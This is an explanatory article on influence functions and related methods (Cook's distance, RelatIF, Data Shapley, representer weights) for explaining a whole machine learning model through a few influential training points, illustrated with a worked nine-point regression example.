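# Explaining a whole model with a few globally influential training points

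## Influence scores and the idea of explaining a model by its training data

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples. A spam filter learns from emails labelled "spam" or "not spam", and a language model learns facts and habits from text. Each example, such as a labelled email or a piece of text, is called a training point. One way to explain a model is to identify the training points that affected it most. An influence function is a mathematical tool for finding them, which estimates how the trained model would change if one training point were left out of the data.

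Statisticians developed influence scores in the 1970s to check whether a few odd observations were distorting an estimate. In 2017 machine learning researchers began using them to explain single predictions, such as why a filter classified a particular email as spam. A later, more ambitious use is to pick perhaps ten training points that explain a whole model's behavior on every input. Such a set is a global summary of the model.

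### Training, gradients and the Hessian

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, which go together under the symbol θ. For a training point zᵢ, the loss L(zᵢ, θ) measures how badly the model does on that point when its parameters are θ. Training by loss minimisation means searching for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all n training points:

R(θ) = (1/n) [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

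The parameters that win this search are θ̂.

As an example, suppose a model predicts a number y from a number x by the rule y = θx, a straight line through the origin whose slope θ is the only parameter. The model is trained on nine points. Two of them, P and Q, are both at (3, 7), another, A, is at (1, 8), and the remaining six are all at (1, 0). Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(y − θx)². The best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², or 50/25, so θ̂ = 2. That line passes one unit below P and Q, six units below A, and two units above each of the zero-valued points.

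The gradient of a point's loss, gᵢ = ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂), describes how fast that loss changes as each parameter changes. It contains one number per parameter, so here it is a single number. A's gradient is −6, so increasing the slope slightly lowers A's loss at a rate of 6 per unit of slope. P and Q have gradients of −3 each. The six zero-valued points have gradients of +2 each, since a steeper line fits them worse. The nine gradients sum to zero because training has finished; otherwise, a small change in slope would lower the average loss.

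The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move or, more loosely, how steeply the loss rises around the best parameters. The steeper the rise, the more tightly the data constrain the parameters, because a smaller move is enough to raise the average loss noticeably. For the nine points, H is a single number, 25/9. The 25 is again the sum of the squares x², to which P and Q contribute 9 each and every other point contributes 1.

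### The effect of leaving one point out

Removing training point i and retraining changes the model's parameters from θ̂ to θ̂₋ᵢ. This may also change the target quantity, a number φ(θ) that describes something of interest about the model. It could be the loss on one input, the average loss on a test set, a regression coefficient, or the gap in accuracy between two groups of people. The leave-one-out effect of point i is the true change in the target quantity, φ(θ̂₋ᵢ) − φ(θ̂).

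Measuring every training point's influence directly takes one retraining per point, so a million points would take a million retrainings. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation at the trained model's parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gave the derivation that most later work on influence functions in machine learning follows.

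The trick is to change the point's weight gradually before thinking about removing it. Give point i a small extra weight ε, and let θ̂(ε) be the parameters that minimise

R(θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ)

At ε = 0 these are the original parameters. Each point already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε = −1/n removes it. The parameters change smoothly between these two values of ε.

All along that path the parameters sit at a minimum, where the gradient is zero:

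∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this condition with respect to ε. The first term changes because the parameters move, which gives H times their rate of movement. The second term changes because the weight grows, which gives gᵢ. There is also a leftover piece, from the way point i's own gradient changes as the parameters move, but it carries a factor of ε and vanishes at ε = 0. What remains is

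H (dθ̂/dε) + gᵢ = 0, so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹gᵢ

This is the influence function proper: the rate at which the parameters respond to extra weight on one point. Removal means moving ε from 0 to −1/n, and if the rate stayed constant over that stretch the parameters would change by

θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹gᵢ

The chain rule then carries the change over to any smooth target quantity:

φ(θ̂₋ᵢ) − φ(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

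The right-hand side is the influence score of point i. The gradient gᵢ is the push that the point exerts on the parameters. H⁻¹ turns that push into a movement, which is larger in directions where the rest of the data put up little of what Koh and Liang call "resistance". The gradient ∇φ measures how sensitive the target quantity is to that movement. Only gᵢ differs between training points, so a researcher can compute H⁻¹∇φ once for each target quantity and multiply it by every gᵢ. Inverting the Hessian H directly is infeasible for a model with millions of parameters, but Koh and Liang showed how to compute H⁻¹∇φ without forming the matrix.

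Sign conventions differ between papers, which often causes confusion. Here a positive score means that removing the point raises the target quantity. If that quantity is a loss, a positive score marks a helpful point, since the model does worse without it. *DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) and *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) use the same convention, and the latter also keeps the factor 1/n in its formula. The best-known formula in Koh and Liang has the opposite sign because it gives the effect of adding weight to a point rather than removing it, as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes in a footnote. Many papers also drop the 1/n, which rescales every score equally and does not change the ranking.

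The derivation assumes that the loss can be differentiated twice. It also assumes that the average loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl; otherwise H may have no inverse. Finally, training must have reached the minimum, because the gradient in the optimality condition is zero only there. Least-squares regression meets these conditions if its inputs are not redundant, and so does logistic regression with a small penalty on large coefficients. In one check, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that it misclassified. They then removed each of the 500 training images with the largest scores, one at a time, and retrained. The estimated changes in loss closely matched the real ones. Neural networks usually violate the assumptions, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, but how much that affects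 the estimates is a separate question.

### Where the estimate falls short

The score is an estimate even when every assumption holds. In the nine-point example, the error is easy to check because refitting takes one division. Suppose we want to explain the slope, and we count a fall in the slope as positive (formally, the target quantity is minus the slope). The formula gives a fall of 6/25 = 0.24 for removing A, and 3/25 = 0.12 for removing P or Q. Removing one of the zero-valued points gives −0.08, which means the line gets steeper. Refitting without A gives a slope of 42/24 = 1.75, a true fall of 0.25. Refitting without P gives 29/16 = 1.8125, a true fall of 0.1875.

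| Point removed | Error of the line (y − 2x) | Leverage | Estimated fall in slope | Exact fall in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (1, 8) | 6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| P or Q, at (3, 7) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.1875 |
| One point at (1, 0) | −2 | 0.04 | −0.08 | −0.083 |

So the estimate is nearly right for A and badly low for P. The difference comes from leverage, which is how strongly a point's inputs let it pull the fitted line towards itself. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015), a set of course notes on regression, describes it as the share of a point's fitted value that comes from the point's own label. Raising P's label from 7 to 8 moves the line at x = 3 up by 0.36, while raising A's label by the same amount moves the line at x = 1 up by only 0.04. For a line through the origin, a point's leverage is its x² divided by the sum of all the x², so P has 9/25 and A has 1/25.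 Leverage doesn't depend on the labels, so P would have the same leverage if it lay exactly on the line, in which case removing it would not change the line.

In least-squares regression, removing a point changes each coefficient by exactly the estimated effect divided by (1 − leverage). For A that is 0.24/0.96 = 0.25, and for P it is 0.12/0.64 = 0.1875. The estimate is therefore 96 per cent of the true effect for A and 64 per cent for P.

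The missing part comes from the leftover term in the derivation, which vanished at ε = 0. The influence function assumes that the curvature of the loss around the best parameters stays the same as the point's weight is removed. But P supplies 9 of the 25 units of curvature, so removing it leaves only 16, while the formula still divides P's push of 3 on the slope by 25. A supplies just one unit, so removing it hardly changes the curvature.

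The ranking in this example is still correct, although P's true effect is three quarters of A's rather than the estimated half. With these leverages, A is truly more influential only if its estimated effect is more than one and a half times P's, and here it is twice P's. Hu and colleagues prove that in some linear regression data sets, the point with the highest score is not the one whose removal changes the prediction most. In their illustration, the point wrongly ranked too low has the highest leverage. They present this as an overlooked flaw, since researchers had widely treated influence functions as accurate for linear models.

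The correction usually matters less when the data set is large. Leverages add up to the number of coefficients in the model (1 in the nine-point example), so when there are many more training points than coefficients, the average leverage is tiny and most scores need almost no correction. Points with unusual inputs are the exception, and someone looking for influential data would want accurate scores for those points.

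### From one prediction to a whole model

Early work on influence was meant to check statistical analyses, not to explain them to others. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to learn how well statistics such as means and trimmed means withstand small disturbances in the data. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, was concerned that a regression's summary statistics can give a distorted picture. Analysts at the time looked for observations that the line fitted badly and for observations with unusual inputs, then had to weigh the two measures against each other to decide which points to try deleting. Cook instead measured how far the coefficients move when a point is deleted and summarized this in a single number, now known as Cook's distance. The formula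 divides by one minus the point's leverage, which avoids rerunning the regression for each deletion. Data sets in this tradition were small, sometimes a couple of dozen observations, and analysts used influence as a diagnostic to find rows that needed a second look.

Koh and Liang instead used the same mathematics to answer the question "Why did the system make this prediction?", measuring how training points influenced the loss on one test input. In one experiment they compared two image classifiers that both correctly recognised the same photograph of a fish. For the simpler one, training images of fish that resembled the photograph pixel by pixel mostly helped, and similar-looking images of dogs mostly hurt. For the neural network, some of the most helpful training images were dogs. Comparing the influence of the training images showed that the two models had reached the same prediction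 in different ways, which the predictions alone could not show.

Another of their experiments is closer to what someone debugging a model would do. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days, after deliberately distorting the data. Of the 24 children under ten, three had been readmitted, and the researchers deleted 20 of those who had not. That left four children, three of them readmitted, and the trained model misjudged many children in the test set. The coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 input features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. So the researchers took one child the model had got wrong and scored every training point by its influence on that prediction. The four children in the training data were the most influential, each 30 to 40 times as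 influential as the next patient.

The result is impressive, but somebody had already noticed a wrong prediction about a child, which gave the investigator a specific prediction to explain from the training data. An explanation of the whole model has to work without such a clue. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that explain models through examples, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) make the usual distinction between local explanations, which account for one decision, and global explanations, which give insight into how the model behaves in general. They note that influential training points can serve for either.

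The formula is easy to extend from local to global explanations, and Bhatt and colleagues do so just by changing the target quantity, φ. The scores explain a prediction when φ is the loss on a single input, and concern the model when φ is the total loss over a data set or a measure of unfairness between groups. When φ is an average loss over many inputs, a training point's score is the average of its scores for the individual inputs.

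Choosing which training examples to show is the harder part. In *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) looked for the training examples most responsible for a given set of predictions. They objected that Koh and Liang's method handles training points one at a time, and that picking several had required an "unmotivated heuristic". That heuristic is to sort the points by score and take the highest.

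The method ranks the entire training set, so a reader needs a selection from it. Spending one minute on each of a million training points would take about eight years of full-time work. Ten examples take ten minutes, and a reader can keep them all in mind and look for what they have in common. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) start from this problem in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*. They scored about 86,600 training examples for their influence on individual outputs of a language model, but evaluated only selections of 1, 5, 10 or 25, which they considered small enough for a person to interpret. They call it naive to simply select the highest-ranking examples. An influence score measures the effect of one training point while all the others are present, so the ten highest-scoring points may well include the same example several times. In the nine-point example, the three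 highest-scoring points are A, P and an exact copy of P.

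## Measuring one point's influence on the whole model

For a single prediction, the fairly obvious choices of target quantity, φ, are the loss on that input and the predicted value. For a whole model there are several reasonable candidates, and the choice affects which training points count as influential. For example, a training point can move the parameters a long way without changing the average test loss, or widen the gap between two groups of people while barely affecting overall accuracy. A list of "globally influential" points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which target was used.

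### Average loss on a test set

For test points t₁, …, tₘ, the average test loss is

φ(θ) = (1/m) [L(t₁, θ) + … + L(tₘ, θ)]

Write ḡ for the average of the test points' gradients. The influence score of training point i is then

(1/n) ḡᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

*Concept Influence* (2026), which scores the training data of language models, gives the sum of these test losses as its example of a target. This target suits someone who wants to know whether the model would do better or worse on new inputs without point i. Researchers often use a validation set instead, which is a second batch of held-out data, and save the test set for a final check. The calculation takes little compute however large the test set is, because it combines the test gradients into one average.

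The scores depend heavily on the test set. In the nine-point example, suppose every test point is at (1, 4), two units above the fitted line. Removing A flattens the line and moves it further from those points, so A is helpful, with a score of +0.48. If the model and training data stay the same but every test point is at (1, 0), two units below the line, the flatter line fits better and A's score is −0.48.

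If half the test points are instead at (1, 4) and the other half at (1, 0), the average test gradient is zero. Every training point, including A and P, then has an average score of zero, even though removing A changes the loss on every test point. In a model with many parameters, the cancellation affects some training points more than others and is harder to notice. A training point that strongly helps half the inputs and strongly harms the rest can score near zero and rank below a point that slightly helps all of them.

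That may be the right answer for someone deciding whether to delete a training point, since the gains and losses do balance, but it is a poor one for someone who wants to know what shaped the model.

### Keeping opposite effects from cancelling

The obvious repair is to drop the signs before adding:

(1/n) [ |∇L(t₁, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ| + … + |∇L(tₘ, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ| ]

On the mixed test set, this counts each test point's effect in full. Averaged over the test points, A scores 0.48, P and Q 0.24 each, and the zero-valued points 0.16 each. The sum measures how much a training point changes the model's behaviour, for better or worse. It also takes more computation, because the program can no longer average the test gradients first and has to compare every training point with every test point.

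*Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026) interprets scores this way in work for Ariel, a space mission to study the atmospheres of distant planets. It measures influence on the predicted value rather than the loss, so a positive score means only that removing the point raises the prediction, which could be good or bad. It singles out the training points with the largest absolute scores for checking. Some of them support physically sensible predictions, and others may carry artefacts of the simulated training data.

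With absolute values, a few test points with very large gradients can decide the whole ranking. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025), a study of influence estimates for language models, calls this "dominance" and calls the cancelling of opposite effects "compensation". It proposes two methods to avoid both problems. In the first, each validation example that the model got right ranks all the training examples by influence, and the ranks are added up, which limits how much any one validation example can contribute. In the second, each validation example gives k votes to the training example with the lowest influence, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. Voting suits the search for harmful data, for which the study sets k to the number of examples to be filtered out. Both methods discard the size of each effect, so a training point that matters a great deal to a few inputs may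 rank below one that matters slightly to many.

Another option is to average influence within groups of test points rather than across all of them. *Towards Dys-XAI* (2026) does this for a model that grades the severity of dysarthria, a speech disorder, on four levels. It averages each training recording's influence over the test recordings at each level, which gives every recording four scores. It then averages these scores over the training recordings at each level to build a four-by-four table. An entry might show that training recordings of severe cases raise the loss on mild ones, which a single overall average could hide. However, the grouping only reveals conflicts between the chosen groups, and effects can still cancel out within a group.

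### How far the whole model moves

All of these targets need a set of test inputs. It's also possible to do without one and measure how far a point's removal moves the model itself. The simplest measure is the length of the parameter change:

‖θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂‖ ≈ (1/n) ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖

For the nine points, this is the size of the estimated change in slope, so A comes first again. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) explains why a large parameter change tends to have a broad effect. A training point's influence on one test loss depends on how much of the parameter change lies along that test point's gradient. A small change matters only to test points whose gradients line up with it, but a very large change needs only modest alignment and so affects many different inputs. The paper uses this observation to discount such training points when explaining single predictions.

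The length of the parameter change depends on the units of the inputs, though. If an analyst switches an input from kilograms to grams, its coefficient becomes a thousand times smaller, and so does any change in that coefficient. The ranking of the training points may then change even though the predictions stay the same. Bhatt and colleagues also warn that the measure may not help much with debugging once a model has even a moderate number of parameters.

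Self-influence avoids the problem of units by weighing each movement by how much it matters to the fit:

Sᵢ = (1/n) gᵢᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Self-influence is the ordinary influence score with the point's own loss as the target. It estimates how much worse the model would fit point i if it had trained without that point.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the loss curves a hundred times more sharply along the second than along the first, so that H is diagonal with entries 1 and 100. One training point has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 20). Leaving out the factors of 1/n, removing the first point moves the parameters by 1 and removing the second moves them by only 0.2. But the second point has the larger self-influence, 4 compared with 1. Because the loss curves more sharply along the second parameter, that parameter moves less, but a move of the same size changes the fit more.

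For models that output probabilities, Barshan and colleagues give self-influence another interpretation. If we draw new labels for the training inputs from the model's predicted probabilities, then slightly change the weight of point i, the loss on each relabeled example changes. The average squared change is proportional to the point's self-influence, computed with the Fisher information matrix (a close relative of the Hessian for such models) in place of H. So self-influence resembles the last section's sum over many test points, but with squares instead of absolute values and test labels drawn from the model's predictions.

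If H has only positive curvature, a training point's self-influence also limits how much it can affect other inputs. The influence of training point i on test point t cannot exceed √(Sᵢ Sₜ) in size, where Sₜ is the same formula computed with the test point's gradient. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rule that the dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. A training point with almost no self-influence therefore has almost no effect on a test point unless Sₜ is unusually large.

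A training point with high self-influence may still have little effect on the model's predictions for other inputs. For example, suppose a spam filter has a separate coefficient for every word and a small penalty on large coefficients. If a word appears in only one training email, that email alone determines the word's coefficient. The email's self-influence can therefore be high, but the coefficient has no effect on emails without the word. High self-influence shows that a point could affect many inputs, but finding out whether it does requires comparing it with actual inputs.

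### Why the training loss gives every point a score of zero

Someone without a test set might use the total training loss as the target:

T(θ) = L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)

It can't distinguish between training points, although it seems a natural choice for explaining what the model learned from its data. Training stops where the gradient of this quantity is zero, so ∇φ in the influence formula is zero and every training point scores zero, whatever its gradient gᵢ. Hu and colleagues point out this problem and note that the squared length of the parameter change, ‖θ − θ̂‖², has it too, because its minimum is at θ̂, where the model has not moved. This is why the last section computed the parameter change first and then measured its length, without using the chain rule.

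The true effects are not zero. The total loss on the nine training points is 31, and removing A and refitting the line raises it to about 31.78. A first-order estimate misses this rise because the original line minimizes the total loss, so the loss grows only with the square of the change in the line's parameters.

So the estimate has to go one step further. Write Δ for the parameter change when point i is removed. The Hessian of the total training loss is nH, because H belongs to the average loss. With the gradient gone, the leading term in the change of T is

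T(θ̂ + Δ) − T(θ̂) ≈ ½ Δᵀ (nH) Δ

Now put in the estimated parameter change, Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹gᵢ. One of the two inverse Hessians cancels against the H in the middle, which leaves

(1/2n) gᵢᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ = ½ Sᵢ

The rise in total training loss is half the point's self-influence. Using the average training loss instead divides the result by a further factor of n, which does not change the ranking.

The factor of one half arises because removing point i has two opposing effects. The loss on point i rises by roughly Sᵢ, while the combined loss on the remaining points falls by roughly half of Sᵢ because the model is now fitted to them alone. For A, the loss on A itself rises by 1.53, the combined loss on the other eight points falls by 0.75, and the net rise is 0.78. The corresponding estimates are 1.44, 0.72 and 0.72.

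Because θ̂ has the lowest total training loss of any parameters, removing a point and retraining can never reduce that total, as long as it still includes the removed point's loss. The sign of a score based on this total therefore can't show that a training point is harmful, however badly mislabelled the point is.

Some models have nonzero first-order scores. When training penalises large coefficients, it minimises the loss plus the penalty, so it ends where the gradient of the loss is equal and opposite to the gradient of the penalty. The resulting scores mostly measure whether removing a point would make the coefficients larger or smaller. Stopping training early also leaves the gradient of the loss nonzero, and the scores then depend on when training stopped.

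The trap may affect the experiments of Bhatt and colleagues, who use the total training loss as a main target. They define the score in two ways. The first estimates the parameters without point i, evaluates the loss at those parameters, and subtracts the original loss. With the training loss as target, this gives roughly half the self-influence. The second replaces that difference with the first-order formula, which gives zero if the model is fully trained and unpenalised. They use training loss to score the training points of a logistic regression on synthetic data. They mention no penalty for their models and do not specify which calculation they used.

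Their ranking picks out particular points, so it is more charitable to assume they used the first calculation. If they used the second on an unpenalised model, the ranking depended on whatever small gradient remained after optimisation. This problem doesn't affect another of their experiments, in which they measured the loss on a validation set to choose 100 influential images of handwritten digits.

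The difference also matters for choosing several points, because Bhatt and colleagues value a set by adding up its points' individual scores. First-order scores can be added this way by construction, but half-self-influences can't. For example, removing A raises the training loss by an estimated 0.72, and removing one zero-valued point raises it by an estimated 0.08. Removing both raises it by an estimated 0.32 rather than 0.80, because removing A flattens the line while removing the other point steepens it, so the two effects partly cancel.

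### Cook's distance and the leverage correction

Cook's distance, the regression diagnostic from 1977, measures the same thing. It adds up the squared changes in all the fitted values after the deletion of an observation, then divides by the number of coefficients p and the estimated noise variance σ̂². In the form that course material from UC San Diego gives, it is

Dᵢ = eᵢ² hᵢ / [p σ̂² (1 − hᵢ)²]

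Here eᵢ is the point's error and hᵢ is its leverage.

For least-squares regression with a loss of half the squared error, self-influence works out at exactly eᵢ²hᵢ. Cook's distance is therefore

Dᵢ = Sᵢ / [p σ̂² (1 − hᵢ)²]

The factor pσ̂² is the same for every point, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The only difference that can is the division by (1 − hᵢ)², which is the leverage correction from the previous section, squared because the parameter change appears twice in the formula. With that correction, Cook's distance is proportional to the exact rise in total training loss.

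In the nine-point example the squared errors add up to 62. There is one coefficient, so σ̂² = 62/8 = 7.75.

| Point removed | Self-influence | Estimated rise in training loss | Exact rise in training loss | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (1, 8) | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| P or Q, at (3, 7) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| One point at (1, 0) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

All the columns rank the points in the same order, but the relative gaps between the points differ. A's self-influence is four times P's, while its Cook's distance is less than twice P's. Squaring has magnified the error in the first-order estimate, which was already largest for P because of its high leverage.

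Cook saw that a single number for a point's overall impact can hide the reason for it. He gave four hypothetical observations with the same distance, ranging from one with a modest error and a leverage of 0.9 to one with an error more than five times its standard error and a leverage of 0.25. He therefore recommended printing the error and the leverage next to the distance. This would also help someone reading a list of influential training points, because a point with a strange label needs a different explanation from one with unusual inputs.

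His first example with real data relates employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. The year with the greatest distance was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War. It had neither the largest standardised error nor the highest leverage, so an analyst checking those two measures separately would not have picked it out.

Cook also proved a regression version of the limit on low-influence points. When each change is measured relative to the prediction's uncertainty, deleting an observation changes the prediction at its own inputs at least as much as any other prediction, so if that change is negligible, the changes to all other predictions are too.

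### Fairness and other kinds of behaviour

Loss treats a model as something that is more or less accurate. People also want to know why a model treats one group worse than another, and the points responsible need not have much effect on the loss. Bhatt and colleagues measure this with a gap that they call equal accuracy. For a classifier with two possible outputs and people in two groups, it is

φ(θ) = |TPR₁ − TPR₂| + |TNR₁ − TNR₂|

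The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive cases in a group that the model labels positive, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of truly negative cases in the group that it labels negative. The gap ranges from 0, when both rates are the same across the groups, to 2.

They test the target on six points. Four lie at the corners of a square, with the two on the left in Group 1 and the two on the right in Group 2. The top two are negative and the bottom two are positive. A fifth point, a negative from Group 1, lies far beyond the top left corner. A logistic regression classifies all five correctly, with a gap of 0. They then add a bad point at the top right, a positive from Group 1 where the original model predicts a negative, and retrain on all six. The new model classifies five of the six correctly, but the gap rises to 1.

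Group 1 now has two positives and two negatives, so a single mistake there would produce a gap of only one half. The mistake must therefore be in Group 2, which has one of each. Fitting the planted point from Group 1 has made the model misclassify someone in Group 2.

The distant fifth point, which the model classifies correctly, has the most influence of the six on the loss, while the planted point has the most influence on the fairness gap. A summary based on loss would therefore have pointed the reader to a harmless outlier.

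The six hand-placed points show only that the two targets can disagree, but the fairness scores also identify different points than a search for errors would when the data are real. In a census data set used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, influence scores marked 428 training points whose removal would narrow the gap between men and women. The original model had classified 418 of them correctly, so a search through its mistakes would have found at most 10.

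The first-order formula also fails for the fairness gap, but for a different reason than with the training loss. The gap depends on counts of right and wrong predictions, and a very small change in the parameters usually flips none of them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The two-step calculation still works, because it estimates the parameters without the point and then counts the predictions again. Replacing the counts with predicted probabilities, which change smoothly, also works, but the score would then measure influence on a slightly different quantity.

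A similar difficulty arises when the target is a kind of behaviour in a language model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) looks for training examples that lead a model to give harmful replies. Harmfulness is judged from the finished text, so it has no gradient, but the probability that the model writes that text does. The study therefore samples ten replies to each test question, scores them for harmfulness, and subtracts the average score for that question. Weighting each reply's gradient by the result gives a combined gradient that points towards more of the behaviour. The study then measures the angle between this gradient and each training example's gradient, without using the Hessian. These angles rank training examples by how well they align with the behaviour, but do not estimate the effect of removing one.

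### A global weight and a local similarity

So far each score has come from picking a target for the whole model. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, start from explanations of single predictions and find a global part inside them. They list properties that such an explanation ought to have. One is that a training point with no effect on the model's prediction for itself should have no effect on any other prediction. Another is that if one point has no effect on a second, the second has none on the first. They prove that any method with these and three more technical properties must give training point i the following share in the prediction for an input x:

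αᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

Each training point has a weight αᵢ that is the same for every input. The kernel K is a function that measures the similarity between two inputs, and it determines which inputs the weight affects.

Influence functions fit this pattern when the target is the predicted value. The weight is then the rate at which the point's loss falls as its own prediction rises. For half the squared error, that rate is the point's error (6 for A, 1 for P and −2 for each zero-valued point). The kernel is the product of the two predictions' gradients with respect to the parameters, with the inverse Hessian between them. In the nine-point example, the kernel with the factor 1/n included is the product of the two inputs divided by 25. A's share in the prediction at x = 3 is 6 × 3/25 = 0.72, which is also the estimated drop in that prediction when A is removed. P's share is 1 × 9/25 = 0.36.

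Ranking training points by the size of αᵢ can misjudge their influence on the whole model, because the weight leaves out how much a point's inputs let it affect the model. Among the nine points, this ranking puts each zero-valued point above P, since an error of 2 is greater than an error of 1, but removing P changes the line more. The kernel accounts for the inputs, so multiplying the squared weight by the point's similarity to itself gives its self-influence, αᵢ² K(xᵢ, xᵢ), which is 36 × 0.04 = 1.44 for A and 1 × 0.36 = 0.36 for P.

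Weights taken at the end of training are also doubtful for neural networks, which often fit their training data almost perfectly. A point that the network has fitted exactly has an error, and therefore a weight, of nearly zero, even if learning it changed the network a great deal. Tsai and colleagues therefore added up each point's weight over the course of training. They compared the two methods by removing up to a tenth of the training data, starting with the points scored as most opposed to a given prediction, and retraining. Better scores should produce a larger rise in that prediction. On images of handwritten digits, the average rise was 3.52 with the accumulated weights and 2.41 with the final ones, using the same kernel. The accumulated weights also produced larger rises on the other three data sets. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the loss flattens out by the end of training and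 its gradients become less informative. The test concerned single predictions, so it supports using accumulated weights to help explain a prediction, but not to rank points by their influence on the whole model.

### Data Shapley

Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, scores training points without influence functions, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Training points are added one at a time in random order, and the model is retrained after each addition. A point's Data Shapley value is the average improvement in performance when it is added, taken over all possible orders. An influence score, by contrast, concerns only removal from the full training set. This difference matters most for duplicates. If either of two identical examples is enough for the model to learn something, removing just one changes nothing, so both have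 a leave-one-out effect of zero. Data Shapley credits whichever copy comes first in each order, so each receives half the credit on average. The values also add up to the total improvement, which makes them attractive for paying the people who supplied the data. Computing them takes a great deal of retraining, so researchers usually settle for a random sample of orders. The values are also harder to interpret, because most of the models in the average are trained on a fraction of the data and will never be used. A high value shows that a point is useful to the learning procedure across many possible data sets, but not necessarily that it shaped the one model that needs explaining.

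## Which points rank highest and which the ranking hides

The training points with the highest influence scores for a chosen target quantity tend to be outliers, mislabelled examples and near-copies. This is because only the gradient gᵢ differs between training points in the influence formula, and a point's gradient is usually large when the model fits that point badly.

### Why badly fitted points come first

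A point's gradient is the rate at which its loss changes with the model's output, multiplied by the rate at which that output changes with the parameters. In the nine-point example, ignoring signs, the first rate is the point's error and the second is its x. A's gradient has a size of 6 because its error is 6 and its x is 1. P's gradient has a size of 3 because its error is 1 and its x is 3.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) proved that the first rate always grows with the loss in a large family of single-output models, including regression with squared error and two-class logistic classifiers. In a logistic classifier, the rate is one minus the probability that the model gives to the point's label. Suppose a spam filter gives an email a 99 per cent probability of being spam. The rate is 0.01 if the email's training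 label is "spam", and 0.99 if it was mislabelled "not spam". Everything else in the formula is the same, so mislabelling makes the email's influence score 99 times as large for any target quantity. Its self-influence becomes 9,801 times as large, because that formula contains the gradient twice.

A training point that moves the model a long way affects its predictions on many inputs. Barshan and colleagues trained a small neural network on CIFAR10, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. For each of 10,000 test images, they found the five training images that helped the prediction most. Only 4,869 different training images filled these 50,000 places, so each appeared about ten times on average. The network gave the correct labels of these training images an average probability of just 0.511.

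Training images recurred almost as often in a logistic regression trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the model fitted the most helpful ones even worse. The five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images came from a set of 4,984, and the model gave those training images' labels an average probability of 0.268. In a third experiment, a network classified surnames by language of origin. The training names that most helped it classify "Vasyukov" as Russian included Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, all Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese.

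Copies have the same gradient and therefore the same score, as P and Q do, so they end up side by side in the ranking. Near-copies have nearly the same gradient, so five slightly different crops of one misleading photograph could take up half of a ten-point list.

A list can also consist entirely of one kind of document. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traces how 236 training documents, half of them Wikipedia edits connected with animal welfare, affected a language model. The researchers repeated the training with the documents in five different orders, and each time the ten most influential documents for animal-welfare questions were all such edits. For general questions about the same subjects, the edits made up no more than half of the most influential documents, the share expected by chance. The first list explains well where the model's views on animal welfare came from, but it doesn't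 show where anything else the model learned came from.

Schoenegger and Roth tested several simple ways of picking examples from a ranking, including taking the highest-scoring ones. The resulting sets were often less representative of a language model's output than random sets of the same size.

### Dividing by the effect on the whole model

Barshan and colleagues proposed relative influence, or RelatIF, to stop the same outliers from explaining every prediction. Ordinary influence ranks training points by how much the loss on a test input would change if each point's weight changed by the same amount. Relative influence instead limits how far reweighting a point may move the whole model, and ranks points by the largest effect each could have on the test input within that limit.

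Giving training point i an extra weight ε moves the parameters by about |ε| ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖. If the model may move by at most δ, the weight can change by at most

|ε| = δ / ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖

The loss on test point t changes by about |ε| |gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ|, where gₜ is the test point's gradient. Putting in the largest allowed ε gives

δ |gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ| / ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖

The limit δ is the same for every training point, so it does not affect the ranking. Each point is ranked by the size of its influence divided by the size of its effect on the parameters. An outlier's weight can change much less than a typical point's before the effect on the parameters reaches the limit.

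Dividing the ratio by the length of the test point's gradient gₜ, which is again the same for every training point, gives the cosine of the angle between gₜ and the parameter change. Relative influence therefore depends only on the direction of the parameter change, while ordinary influence also depends on its length.

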